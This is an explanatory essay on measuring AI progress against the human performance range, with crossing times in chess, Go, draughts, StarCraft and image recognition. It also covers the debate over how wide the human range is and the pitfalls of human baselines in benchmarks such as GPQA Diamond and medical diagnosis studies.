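# Measuring AI progress against the range of human performance

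## The human range and why forecasters time it

Chess programs took about fifty years to go from the level of a human beginner to surpassing every human player. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress, dates the start of this period to 1957, when what was probably the first complete chess program played at roughly beginner strength. It dates the end to 2006, when the program Rybka had a higher rating than any person had reached by 2020. IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match does not establish a higher rating. The 1957 date is uncertain because it rests on a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find the data behind it.

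Forecasters collect figures like this because human performance is a convenient scale for measuring AI. Most mental work has no natural unit of ability, but almost every kind has beginners, ordinary practitioners and a best performer.

### Terms

The human range on a task is the span of performance from a weak or untrained person to the best person. In chess it runs from about 800 rating points to 2,882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. The crossing time is the time between AI first matching a lower human mark and first matching an upper one. In chess, AI took 49 years to go from beginner to best. Moving either mark changes the crossing time, so the figure means little unless both marks are stated. The median-to-top gap is the part of the range from the median member of a field to the best. If the average chess player, at about 1,500 points, stands in for the median, the gap is nearly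 1,400 points, about twice the distance from beginner to average.

Those points are Elo ratings, which are computed from wins and losses so that the difference between two players' ratings implies their chances of winning. Under the usual formula, a player who is d points stronger expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76, and the 700 points between a beginner and an average player give the average player about 0.98.

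Elo ratings have no maximum, and the best chess program was rated 3,558 by July 2020. Most tests do have a maximum score, and they saturate when systems score so close to it that the test can no longer distinguish between them. If five systems each answer 98 or 99 questions out of 100 correctly, their order is mostly luck.

Where there are no matches to count, forecasters place an AI within the distribution of human scores. A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so a candidate at the 84th percentile did better than 84 in every 100. A standard deviation (SD) is a unit of spread. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, one SD above the median is about the 84th percentile and two SDs about the 98th. The number of people falls quickly beyond that. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* calculates that in a profession of 2 million, one SD above the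 median is roughly rank 300,000 and four SDs is rank 63.

The same essay measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A developer who uses ten times as much compute, with an algorithm that needs only a tenth as much for the same result, has raised effective compute a hundredfold. The unit is useful here because faster growth in companies' budgets can reduce the number of years AI takes to cross a given range of ability, even if that range is no easier to cross.

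### What a crossing time tells a forecaster

A crossing time estimates how long society has between AI that is useful in a field and AI that surpasses everyone in it. During that time, people can use the systems, see how they fail and still check much of their output. The forum post *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* applies the idea to AI as a whole, arguing that the breadth of human ability determines how long the world has between AI capable enough to matter economically and AI capable enough to threaten human survival. The length of that period affects whether researchers could make AI safe by trial and error, correcting each generation of systems before a much stronger one arrives. They could try and discard several methods if it lasted thirty years, but would have to succeed on the first attempt if it lasted a week.

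How fast AI crosses the human range in one field is only a loose guide to its progress across the whole economy, since a program that beats everyone at chess can do nothing else. Some forecasters therefore measure a different interval. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes an earlier model by Tom Davidson that estimated the effective compute separating AI able to automate 20% of tasks from AI able to automate all of them. That interval covers growth in the number of tasks AI can do, while the time to cross the human range covers improvement at a single task. The AI Futures Project itself uses the human range to measure performance above it, defining superintelligence by a multiple of the gap between median and top human performance.

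### The village idiot and Einstein

The dispute behind these measurements began with a diagram that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, used to show in lectures. Its first line, which ran from "village idiot" to Einstein, showed how intelligence looks in everyday life. Its second line placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end and continued to the right. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky called the distance from the idiot to Einstein tiny "in the space of brain designs". He argued that both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, that any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments to the same design, and that the gap between the idiot and a chimpanzee is far larger. One member of his audience, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, disagreed, telling him in 2006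 that Einstein should be far off to the right.

The essay gives distances between designs but no dates. The claim about time also assumes that if the two brains are nearly the same design, whoever can build the first can soon build the second. Yudkowsky evidently assumed this too, since he has more recently conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from one to the other. The blogger Scott Alexander described the extreme version in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). In his example, if AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, then for all anyone knows it could match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

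Yudkowsky gave the premise about brains more support in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Humans have roughly four times the cortical volume of chimpanzees and six times the prefrontal cortex, and he judged the practical return to be far more than fourfold. Among humans, brain size and IQ correlate at only about 0.3, so a genius does not need a brain twice the usual size. People with essentially the same brain volume, 1,250 cubic centimetres, produced every technology in recorded history.

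He and Nate Soares return to the chimpanzee in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They draw a comparison with nuclear fission, where a little more uranium turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away, although the underlying physics is the same. Brains grew step by step in the human lineage, yet humans ended up vastly more capable than chimpanzees. They argue that smooth progress in AI therefore doesn't guarantee a slow passage through the human range, and that by the time AI is slightly better than every human at every mental task, there may be little time left to react. They add that their wider case about the danger of superintelligence does not depend on a fast passage. The chimpanzee comparison bears less directly on crossing times than it seems to, because it concerns the jump into the human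 range and leaves open how long AI would take to cross it.

Contrary to the diagram, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is large compared with the space below it, provided one measures performance on tasks people care about. On most tasks, some people are completely unable to perform, while the best people in a field often do many times better than mediocre ones. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, about a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100, even though all of them had chosen to enter a hard contest. Physical abilities also vary widely, and the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. In chess, Go and checkers, AI programs appear to have needed decades to get from low human performance to the top.

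AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its cases are board games, and that nobody knows how much of the spread among people comes from general ability and how much from practice. Pay is another common proxy for differences in skill, but it can exaggerate them. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* points out that a tiny edge in quality can earn an enormous premium where hiring more people cannot make up for lower quality.

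*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* goes further, claiming that median practitioners are often much closer to beginners than to the best in the world. The chess ratings above fit this claim. Some of the post's other examples, such as the median person's inability to invent general relativity, do not support it, because the median person by definition cannot do what only the very best people have managed, however narrow the range is.

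### Similar brains and broken machines

Wide differences in performance do not by themselves refute Yudkowsky's argument. He could accept every figure above and still hold that, because human brains are so alike, an engineer would need little effort to get from the worst performance to the best. Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes that inference in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She grants that human brains are nearly identical but denies that anything follows about how hard they are to build. The smartest people may have better-made copies of the same design rather than better-designed brains.

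Grace illustrates this with a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach hundreds of miles per hour and others barely crawl. The slow rocket car has a broken fuel tank, and an afternoon's repair restores its speed because nearly all the design work is already done. An amateur building her own car, still slower than the worst of them, has done none of that work, so she would be wrong to conclude that once she gets to two miles per hour the rest will follow quickly. Grace also gives a blunter example. The brain of a dead person closely resembles that of a living one, yet AI surpassed the performance of the dead long ago and did not then quickly surpass that of the living.

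In the biological version of the argument, new harmful mutations arise in every generation and natural selection removes them at a limited rate, so a population always carries some. If many of them damage cognition, people will differ in cognitive ability for that reason alone. According to AI Impacts, the balance between mutation and selection depends on the mutation rate, the strength of selection for intelligence and the harm done by the average mutation.

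In the simplest textbook model of this balance, the spread of human ability doesn't depend on how hard it is to design a better brain. Each person acquires U new harmful mutations on average, each mutation lowers ability by an amount a, and each unit of lost ability reduces reproductive success by a small fraction b. Selection against a single mutation then has strength ab. The number of mutations a person carries settles into a Poisson distribution with mean U/(ab), so the standard deviation of ability is the square root of aU/b. That expression has no term for design difficulty, so the spread would be the same whether improving on the human design took a weekend or a thousand years. Similarly, we can learn little about how hard a machine was to build, or would be to improve, from how easily it breaks when one part is damaged.

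Grace presents her argument as conditional. It depends on harmful mutations accounting for much of the variation in human intelligence, and she offers no genetic data to show that they do. She also makes an exception for the case where the harm done by a single mutation (a in the model) tends to match the size of the step an engineer could easily make. The spread among people would then carry information about engineering.

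The argument also limits what her own side can claim. If the spread among people reveals little about the difficulty of design, a wide spread doesn't prove that progress is slow any more than similar brains prove that it is fast. AI Impacts accepts this and says that without knowing where human variation comes from, one can conclude very little from it about the pace of AI. Its case that machines cross the human range slowly therefore relies on their past performance.

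### Alexander's explanations

Alexander found Yudkowsky's reasoning intuitively compelling and Grace's data convincing, and he tried to reconcile them in his 2017 essay. He first considered harmful mutations, which he thought could explain why people differ, but not why those differences should look large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

Perhaps, then, the brain is hardware built for other purposes. It solves hard problems of motion whenever someone catches a ball, yet most people cannot multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. Alexander compares it to an expensive gaming computer that can only run Minecraft, so its owner has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. On this view, good chess players use more of the brain's power than bad ones do, and even a bad player's brain is far more powerful than his chess suggests. Alexander objected that driving ought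 to suit the brain's native abilities, yet self-driving cars in 2017 seemed to him stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

Another possibility is that AI is far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average falls within the human range. Alexander believed this happens but found it odd that the average would fall there so often. The possibility also casts doubt on the line in Yudkowsky's diagram. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophical paper on linear scales of intelligence, observes that such a scale places narrow AI below people, even where it outperforms them, because it can do so few things.

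Alexander thought the explanation that best fitted the data was that humans are so far beyond other animals that even modest damage can create large differences in ability. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score and kept the same pace, it would need more than 37 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. Alexander found this somewhat reassuring, but he mostly discounted that reassurance because, if evolution could stretch intelligence so far so quickly, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists.

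He had little evidence for the scale. In one sample of 46 men, brain volumes ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres. That difference is not much smaller than the one between the smallest of those brains and a chimpanzee's. But brain volume is a poor guide to ability, because Yudkowsky puts its correlation with IQ at 0.3.

### What each side predicts

If Yudkowsky's view, as it is commonly read, is right, measured crossing times should be short, especially compared with the time AI took to reach the bottom of the human range. AI should not stay at the level of a mediocre employee for years. If AI Impacts is right, AI should stay at that level for years in field after field, and the crossing should take up a large part of the technology's history. Alexander's candidate explanations have more specific implications. If the brain is badly suited to chess, crossings should be slow in abstract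 games and faster in seeing or moving, where even weak performers use the brain's full power. If AI's abilities are merely uneven, the crossing time will depend on how much weight the measurer gives each part of the task.

AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in several cases, from about fifty years for chess to three years for ImageNet, an image recognition test on which the range ran from an untrained person to a trained one. Neither camp has to accept such cases as decisive. Yudkowsky's argument concerns minds with general intelligence, and chess programs share no design with such minds. AI Impacts acknowledges that general intelligence may behave differently from skill at games, and that past rates would be a poor guide if AI began to improve itself. It maintains that the size of the human range relative to the range below it would still be informative.

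The data needed to time AI's progress through the human range is also sometimes missing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project, took up AI Impacts' call to time AI from the worst human performance to the average and from there to superhuman, but ended up mostly studying something else. It found that for some tasks, developers had tested their programs only against experts, so there is no record of when AI reached the lower levels.

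## Choosing the people to compare with and measuring them

In September 2024 OpenAI reported two results for a version of its o1 model with extra training in programming. In simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming website, it did better than 93% of competitors. At that year's International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, it ranked in the 49th percentile. The two contests had different problems, but they also draw different competitors. Anyone can enter a Codeforces contest, whereas each country sends only a few of its best students to the IOI.

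Measuring AI against people requires choosing a reference group, a test and the conditions under which both sides take it. The reference group's score on the test is the human baseline. The conditions include the time allowed, the tools and the number of attempts, and they can matter as much as the choice of people. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that a model scored 213 points at the International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem and ten hours in total. The system generated many candidate programs and used a selection method to choose which to submit. OpenAI estimates that submitting candidates at random would have earned 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

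### Meanings of "human level"

"Human level" can mean the level of the median adult, the median professional, the median competition entrant or the best person alive, and their scores can differ greatly. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, crowd workers scored 34.5%, while the test's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. An AI that scored 60% on either test would be above the lower human score and far below the higher one. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected these human scores to place people and AI models on one scale.

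The median adult is a sensible standard for things nearly everyone does, such as everyday reasoning. It is little use for specialist skills, because most adults have never learned them. An AI can beat someone who knows no organic chemistry and still be no help to a chemist. The median professional is a more useful standard for employers, although it is lower if trainees count as members of the profession. Competitions provide the best records because they score many people under the same rules, but their entrants are unusually keen and practised. An AI must beat the best person alive to surpass humanity, but that standard depends on a single performer, whose record someone else may break.

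*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", and scores systems from 0% to 100% against that standard. Testers still have to decide whose scores represent that kind of person.

### Percentiles of skilled adults

Google DeepMind has published two schemes that use percentiles to make such comparisons more exact. The first, *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), sorts AI systems by how well they perform and by whether they do one kind of task or many. The table gives the levels with examples from the time.

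| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Crowd work by people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
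| 4: Exceptional (first named "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

"Skilled adults" means only adults who have the skill being tested. For example, testers would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the chatbots Emerging overall.

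Restricting the group keeps the scale meaningful for specialist work, since a surgical system has to match the median surgeon. The drawback is that the group changes with every task. The 50th percentile may mean ordinary competence in a skill that a billion people have, but years of training in one that a few thousand have. Somebody also has to decide who has the skill, which is easy to get wrong. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people can draw. By their own definition, it needed to beat 90% of people who can draw to earn that rating.

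The scale is also coarse at the top. In a profession of 2 million, 20,000 people are above the 99th percentile, and a system that reaches that percentile stays at Level 4 until it beats them all. If ability follows a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 2.3 SDs above the median and the best of 2 million people is about 5 SDs above it, so more than half of the gap between the median and the top lies between Levels 4 and 5.

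Morris and colleagues did not supply a test. They left open which tasks should count, what share of them a system must pass, and whether the people it is compared with should have AI tools. The placements in their table are therefore estimates.

### A representative sample of adults

The second scheme, from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), has a different reference group and divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

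Testers would first give the AI a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the AI cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. Finally, testers would calculate what percentage of the sample the AI outperforms on each faculty.

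The result is a profile of ten percentiles instead of a single level. A system below the median on even one faculty probably struggles with some real tasks that most people can do. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. The reference group is the same for every faculty, so the 70th percentile in memory and the 70th in reasoning refer to the same population. This makes the scheme good at showing uneven abilities.

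A representative sample of adults cannot place an AI among experts. A sample of 1,000 would have only about ten people above the 99th percentile, and probably no practising cardiologists. It would have less than a 10% chance of including anyone from the top 1 in 10,000 on a given ability. An AI could therefore beat everyone in the sample and still be well short of the best person alive. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that any practical sample will probably miss part of the human range, and say that even a 99th-percentile profile would need further scrutiny. Their sample also leaves out people with less schooling, so it doesn't quite represent the adult population.

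It is hard to test people and AI systems under equal conditions. Burnell and colleagues want to test AI systems with whatever tools are built into them, and to give people the same tools. But if an AI can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching instead of memory. Giving people a search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory. They suggest deciding how to handle this for each test separately. So far they have illustrated their profiles only with hypothetical systems, and they say that existing tests leave large gaps in attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

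### Two expert scores on GPQA Diamond

Two teams can measure the same kind of group and get different results. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. One group of experts, who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field, scored 81.2%. Another group, PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI, scored 69.7%, a difference of about 23 questions.

OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3% in September 2024, and OpenAI announced that it was the first model to surpass human experts on the test. o1 beat the experts OpenAI had recruited by about 15 questions, but it was still about eight questions behind the other group. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised its score only to 78.0%. AI had therefore reached expert level on this test by September 2024 if we use the lower baseline. OpenAI's best model was still below the higher baseline, which gives a later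 date. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, so AI is now ahead of both groups. The choice of baseline still affects any calculation that uses the date when AI reached expert level.

The way the questions were selected may explain part of the discrepancy. Artificial Analysis quotes a third pair of figures, 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access, which probably describe the larger GPQA test from which the Diamond questions come. On the Diamond questions, the non-experts in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. People rarely do worse than chance unless someone has selected the questions they got wrong. If the test's creators also favoured questions that their experts had answered correctly, 81.2% overstates those experts' ability,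 and a new group would score lower on the same questions. In that case, 69.7% would be the better estimate of how a new expert would score.

An average across subjects also hides large differences between them. On single attempts, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry, so its entire lead over the 69.7% mark came from physics. A fair claim about chemistry would require comparing o1's score with the chemists' own. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD holder in all respects.

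### Which doctors, and with what help

In Microsoft's studies of medical diagnosis, the humans worked under different rules from the AI. The AI system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), coordinates several AI agents to simulate a medical consultation. It starts from a patient's first complaint, then asks questions and orders tests before making a diagnosis. The hard cases were 304 simulations based on cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

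In the first version of the work, the system diagnosed 85% of these cases correctly, compared with 19.9% for 21 American and British doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes this as beating experienced physicians fourfold. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that the doctors were all generalists and that the rules barred them from consulting search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI. Few doctors would work on a baffling case without any of that help.

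The version that Microsoft published in *Science* in 2026 let physicians use reference materials. Physicians scored 36.1% and the AI 83.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The reference materials probably explain part of why physicians scored higher than in the other version, but the studies differed in other ways too, so we can't tell from the two scores how much.

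The 2026 physicians were still generalists working alone. Specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the study included neither. The result is strong evidence that the AI beats a lone generalist with reference books on simulated cases of this kind. A hospital deciding whether to consult the AI or its own specialists would need a comparison with those specialists. The choice of cases also affects the gap. On 325 emergency cases, which are closer to a generalist's ordinary work, physicians scored 46.8% and the AI 80.3%, a gap of about 34 points instead of 47.

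The AI's lead over these individual doctors would have been large even without the possibly unfair advantage of using a team of agents, because coordinating the agents made little difference to accuracy. UA.News reports that GPT-5, given a short prompt without Microsoft's coordination, scored 78.9% on the hard cases.

### Faults in human baselines

In a paper for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, Wei and colleagues examined the human baselines that AI developers and researchers use. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, they concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI, and they offered a checklist for improving them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites their criticism that developers claim a model is "above human average" without defining how expert the humans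 were.

STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, a developer that uses a human baseline should describe the people and how it recruited them, give statistics on their performance, state any differences between their test and the AI's, and explain how it elicited their performance. A developer without a baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only what developers disclose, so a report could satisfy it and still rest on a poor baseline, though readers would be able to see that the baseline was poor.

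The human's test and the AI's can differ without anyone intending it. For one of its models, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. A human score on the original version would no longer be a fair comparison, because those people could choose from a list of answers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found that the companies supplied many of the recommended details inconsistently and that a few details appeared in none of the reports.

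The most obvious weakness of many baselines is how few people they include. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection includes a test of visual reasoning with a perfect human score from three volunteers, and a test of common sense with nine participants. The human baselines for ImageNet, the image recognition test, also come from very few people. If three in ten people would struggle with a test, three randomly chosen volunteers would include none of them about a third of the time. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of five experts will typically be off by nearly 7 points, and the average of 50 by about 2. Some baselines are estimates rather than measurements, such as the MMLU paper's 89.8% for experts.

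A group's score also depends on how its members' results are combined. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, about 40 strong undergraduates and specialists worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. Their score of 35% counts every problem that at least one team solved, so it may be higher than any single team's score, and adding more teams could raise it but not lower it.

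A low score may also reflect a lack of effort. Crowd workers whose pay doesn't depend on accuracy have little reason to spend twenty minutes on a hard question. Some test creators require a qualifying exam, and the non-experts who took GPQA had incentives to do well. Unfamiliarity also lowers scores. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer, the human mark of 72.4% comes from computer science students who didn't know the software, and regular users would presumably do better. The skill of human testers also affects how long they take to complete tasks, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, uses to rate task length. If the comparison is meant to be with capable, motivated people, these faults lower the human mark and make AI appear to reach it too early.

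Self-selection can make the human scores used for comparison too high or too low. People who enter a contest tend to be better at it than people who don't, so an AI's percentile among entrants understates its position among all adults. Many Putnam entrants who scored zero would still rank near the top of a random sample of adults in mathematics. Paid testing may have the opposite bias. The best surgeons and engineers are busy and well paid, so the professionals who accept a modest fee for an afternoon of questions may be weaker than the average in their field.

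### People who improve or use AI

Human performance also changes over time. Chess players now train against programs stronger than any person, which Morris and colleagues give as an example of people and AI working together. If this training improves their play, it also raises the human standard against which AI is measured, and an old baseline will underestimate what people can do.

AI assistance is a harder problem because it makes it unclear what the baseline measures. People who take a test without AI may not be working the way they now do in their jobs, but if they use AI, their scores partly reflect the AI's abilities. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing an AI system with what it would replace in practice. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a person driving a car that has modern driver-assistance features.

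*Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) objects to the convention of comparing AI alone with people alone and considering a problem solved once the AI beats the human baseline. Kulveit and colleagues would keep such tests for basic screening but put more weight on how well people and AI perform together, using real participants for systems close to release. They cite a study in which people working with AI judged the quality of medical evidence more accurately than either did alone. They also cite evidence that making an AI more accurate by itself can make the team less effective, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

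This gives forecasters another date to watch, when people can no longer improve on what AI does alone. That may come years after AI overtakes unaided people, and in the interval an expert who would lose a direct contest with AI still adds something. Kulveit and colleagues argue from the social harm of replacing workers, but the distinction is useful even to someone who does not share that concern.

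### Keeping a baseline fixed

An imperfect human baseline can still show a trend if it stays the same throughout. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 50.6% on GPQA Diamond and o1 scored 77.3%, a gain of nearly 27 points regardless of which experts they are compared with. An error in the baseline affects only the date on which AI appears to pass it. If AI scores are rising by r points a year and the baseline is wrong by e points, the date is wrong by about e/r years. The two GPQA baselines differ by 11.5 points, which would move the date by about seven months if scores were rising by 20 points a year, and by more than two years if they were rising by 5. The same error therefore shifts the date more near the top of a test, where scores usually rise more slowly.

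Crossing times are partly protected against errors in the human marks. If the lower and upper marks are both too low by the same amount, the dates when AI reaches them shift together, and the time between them hardly changes while progress is steady. If only the upper mark is wrong, the crossing time is off by as much as the upper date. This is a real risk because the upper mark often comes from a handful of experts and the lower one from hundreds of crowd workers.

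The ratio of an AI's score to a human baseline can change because the baseline changes. In Microsoft's first study, the AI's score was more than four times the doctors', and in the second it was 2.3 times. The AI's own score fell by less than two points between the studies, so the ratio nearly halved mainly because the doctors' score was higher in the second.

A fixed baseline also stops being informative once a test saturates. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes GPQA as clearly saturated, and further gains on it are a poor measure of how far AI has moved beyond experts. A new test requires measuring people again, which testers often put off. Epoch AI says it has no strong human baseline for one of its own suggested replacements, matching pieces of furniture to the steps in an assembly manual. It has only run light experiments, which suggest that people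 can finish in well under half an hour.

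## Timing AI from beginner to best human in games and image recognition

AI Impacts has timed AI's progress through the human range in six fields: chess, Go, draughts (checkers), the computer game StarCraft, ImageNet image recognition, and the detection of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. It followed roughly the same procedure each time.

The researchers choose a metric on which both people and machines have results. For chess they use Elo ratings, and for ImageNet they use the share of images labelled correctly. For draughts and StarCraft, they ask whether a program can beat a given kind of player. They then set a lower mark, usually the performance of a beginner, and an upper mark, ideally that of the best person in the world, and find the year in which a machine first passed each. They record progress below the lower mark and above the upper mark separately, so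 the time taken to cross the human range doesn't grow when machines keep improving after beating everyone.

A crossing time measures how long a field took to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human, so the two dates usually belong to different systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed human chess players after hours of playing against itself, but *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* does not count that as a crossing, because other programs had reached a low human level decades earlier.

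| Field | Lower mark | Upper mark | Crossing time | Recorded progress above the upper mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 800 Elo, 1957 | Highest human rating, 2006 | 49 years | At least 14 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 years | At least 3 years |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | World champion, 1994 | About 38 years | 13 years, to perfect play |
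| StarCraft | New player, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | 20 years | At least 2 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | None (just below expert level, 1996) | Ophthalmologists, 2016 | 20 years, for the top of the range only | Not recorded |
| ImageNet | Median of five untrained volunteers, 2012 | Better of two trained annotators, 2015 | 3 years | At least 5 years |

Two of these durations differ from the published ones. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives about 21 years, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) gives about ten years, but the dates each one cites are 20 years apart.

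### The evidence for chess and Go

The date when chess programs reached beginner level is less certain than the date when they passed the best human. Like Moravec's graph, a 2002 graph by L. Stephen Coles that AI Impacts found gives no sources, and it puts a machine above 1,000 points in about 1950. AI Impacts used Moravec's later date partly because it shortens the time between the two levels, which counts against AI Impacts' own view that the human range is wide. The date for passing the best human comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rated Rybka 1.2 at 2,902 in 2006, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2,851. The comparison is imperfect because Elo ratings depend on the opponents a player meets, and chess programs mostly play each other.

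These doubts change the answer by years, not decades. Going from beginner to best human took 56 years if we start from Coles's date, and 40 if we end with Deep Blue's victory in 1997.

The early record is worse for Go because programs did not enter human tournaments and so had no ratings. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* relies on what Grace (2020) calls informed guesses by David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and by a Go wiki. These guesses suggest that programs were better than beginners by 1987, but not when they first became so. The first Go program dates from 1968, so going from beginner to best human took between 30 and 49 years.

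The upper date for Go, 2017, depends on an inference. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match in May 2017, but that match alone is no better evidence than Deep Blue's. By October, DeepMind had a new version that beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Grace reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half. An 89% score corresponds to an Elo lead of about 363 points. A player with that lead over the May version would lose a three-game match only about 3% of the time, so Ke Jie was probably not that far ahead. The argument assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to another, which is not always true in games, but it makes 2017 a reasonable date.

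Starting the range at a higher skill level would have given a very different figure. Slate Star Codex notes that Go programs took six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion.

### Draughts, StarCraft and eye disease

The draughts dates in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* come mostly from Wikipedia, which AI Impacts found to contain several discrepancies. Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated a draughts program on television in 1956. AI Impacts infers that it played at least as well as a beginner, partly from a report that IBM's share price rose by fifteen points when shareholders saw it. In 1962 the program beat a man who became Connecticut state champion four years later, so it was certainly past beginner level by then. Counting from 1962 would shorten the time taken to cross the human range to 32 years.

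In 1994, the checkers program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Chinook took the title without showing that it was the stronger player. Tinsley was also so far ahead of his nearest rival that a program could have been better than everyone else for some time without matching him.

The evidence for StarCraft is weak for both the beginner date and the best-human date. Korzekwa dates beginner level to 1998, the year the game came out, based on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The date for best-human level is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0, though Komincz apparently finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. The two dates also come from different games, because AlphaStar played the sequel, StarCraft II.

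The match was not quite fair either. Korzekwa's *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019) reports that in one game AlphaStar averaged 180 commands a minute and MaNa 270. But many of MaNa's commands did nothing useful, while AlphaStar was fastest in combat. In every game it won against MaNa, it had bursts of nearly 500 or more accurate commands a minute, whereas professionals usually peak at 200 to 350 in combat. It could also see the whole map at once. A version that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, lost to MaNa in January 2019, though it had trained for only half as long.

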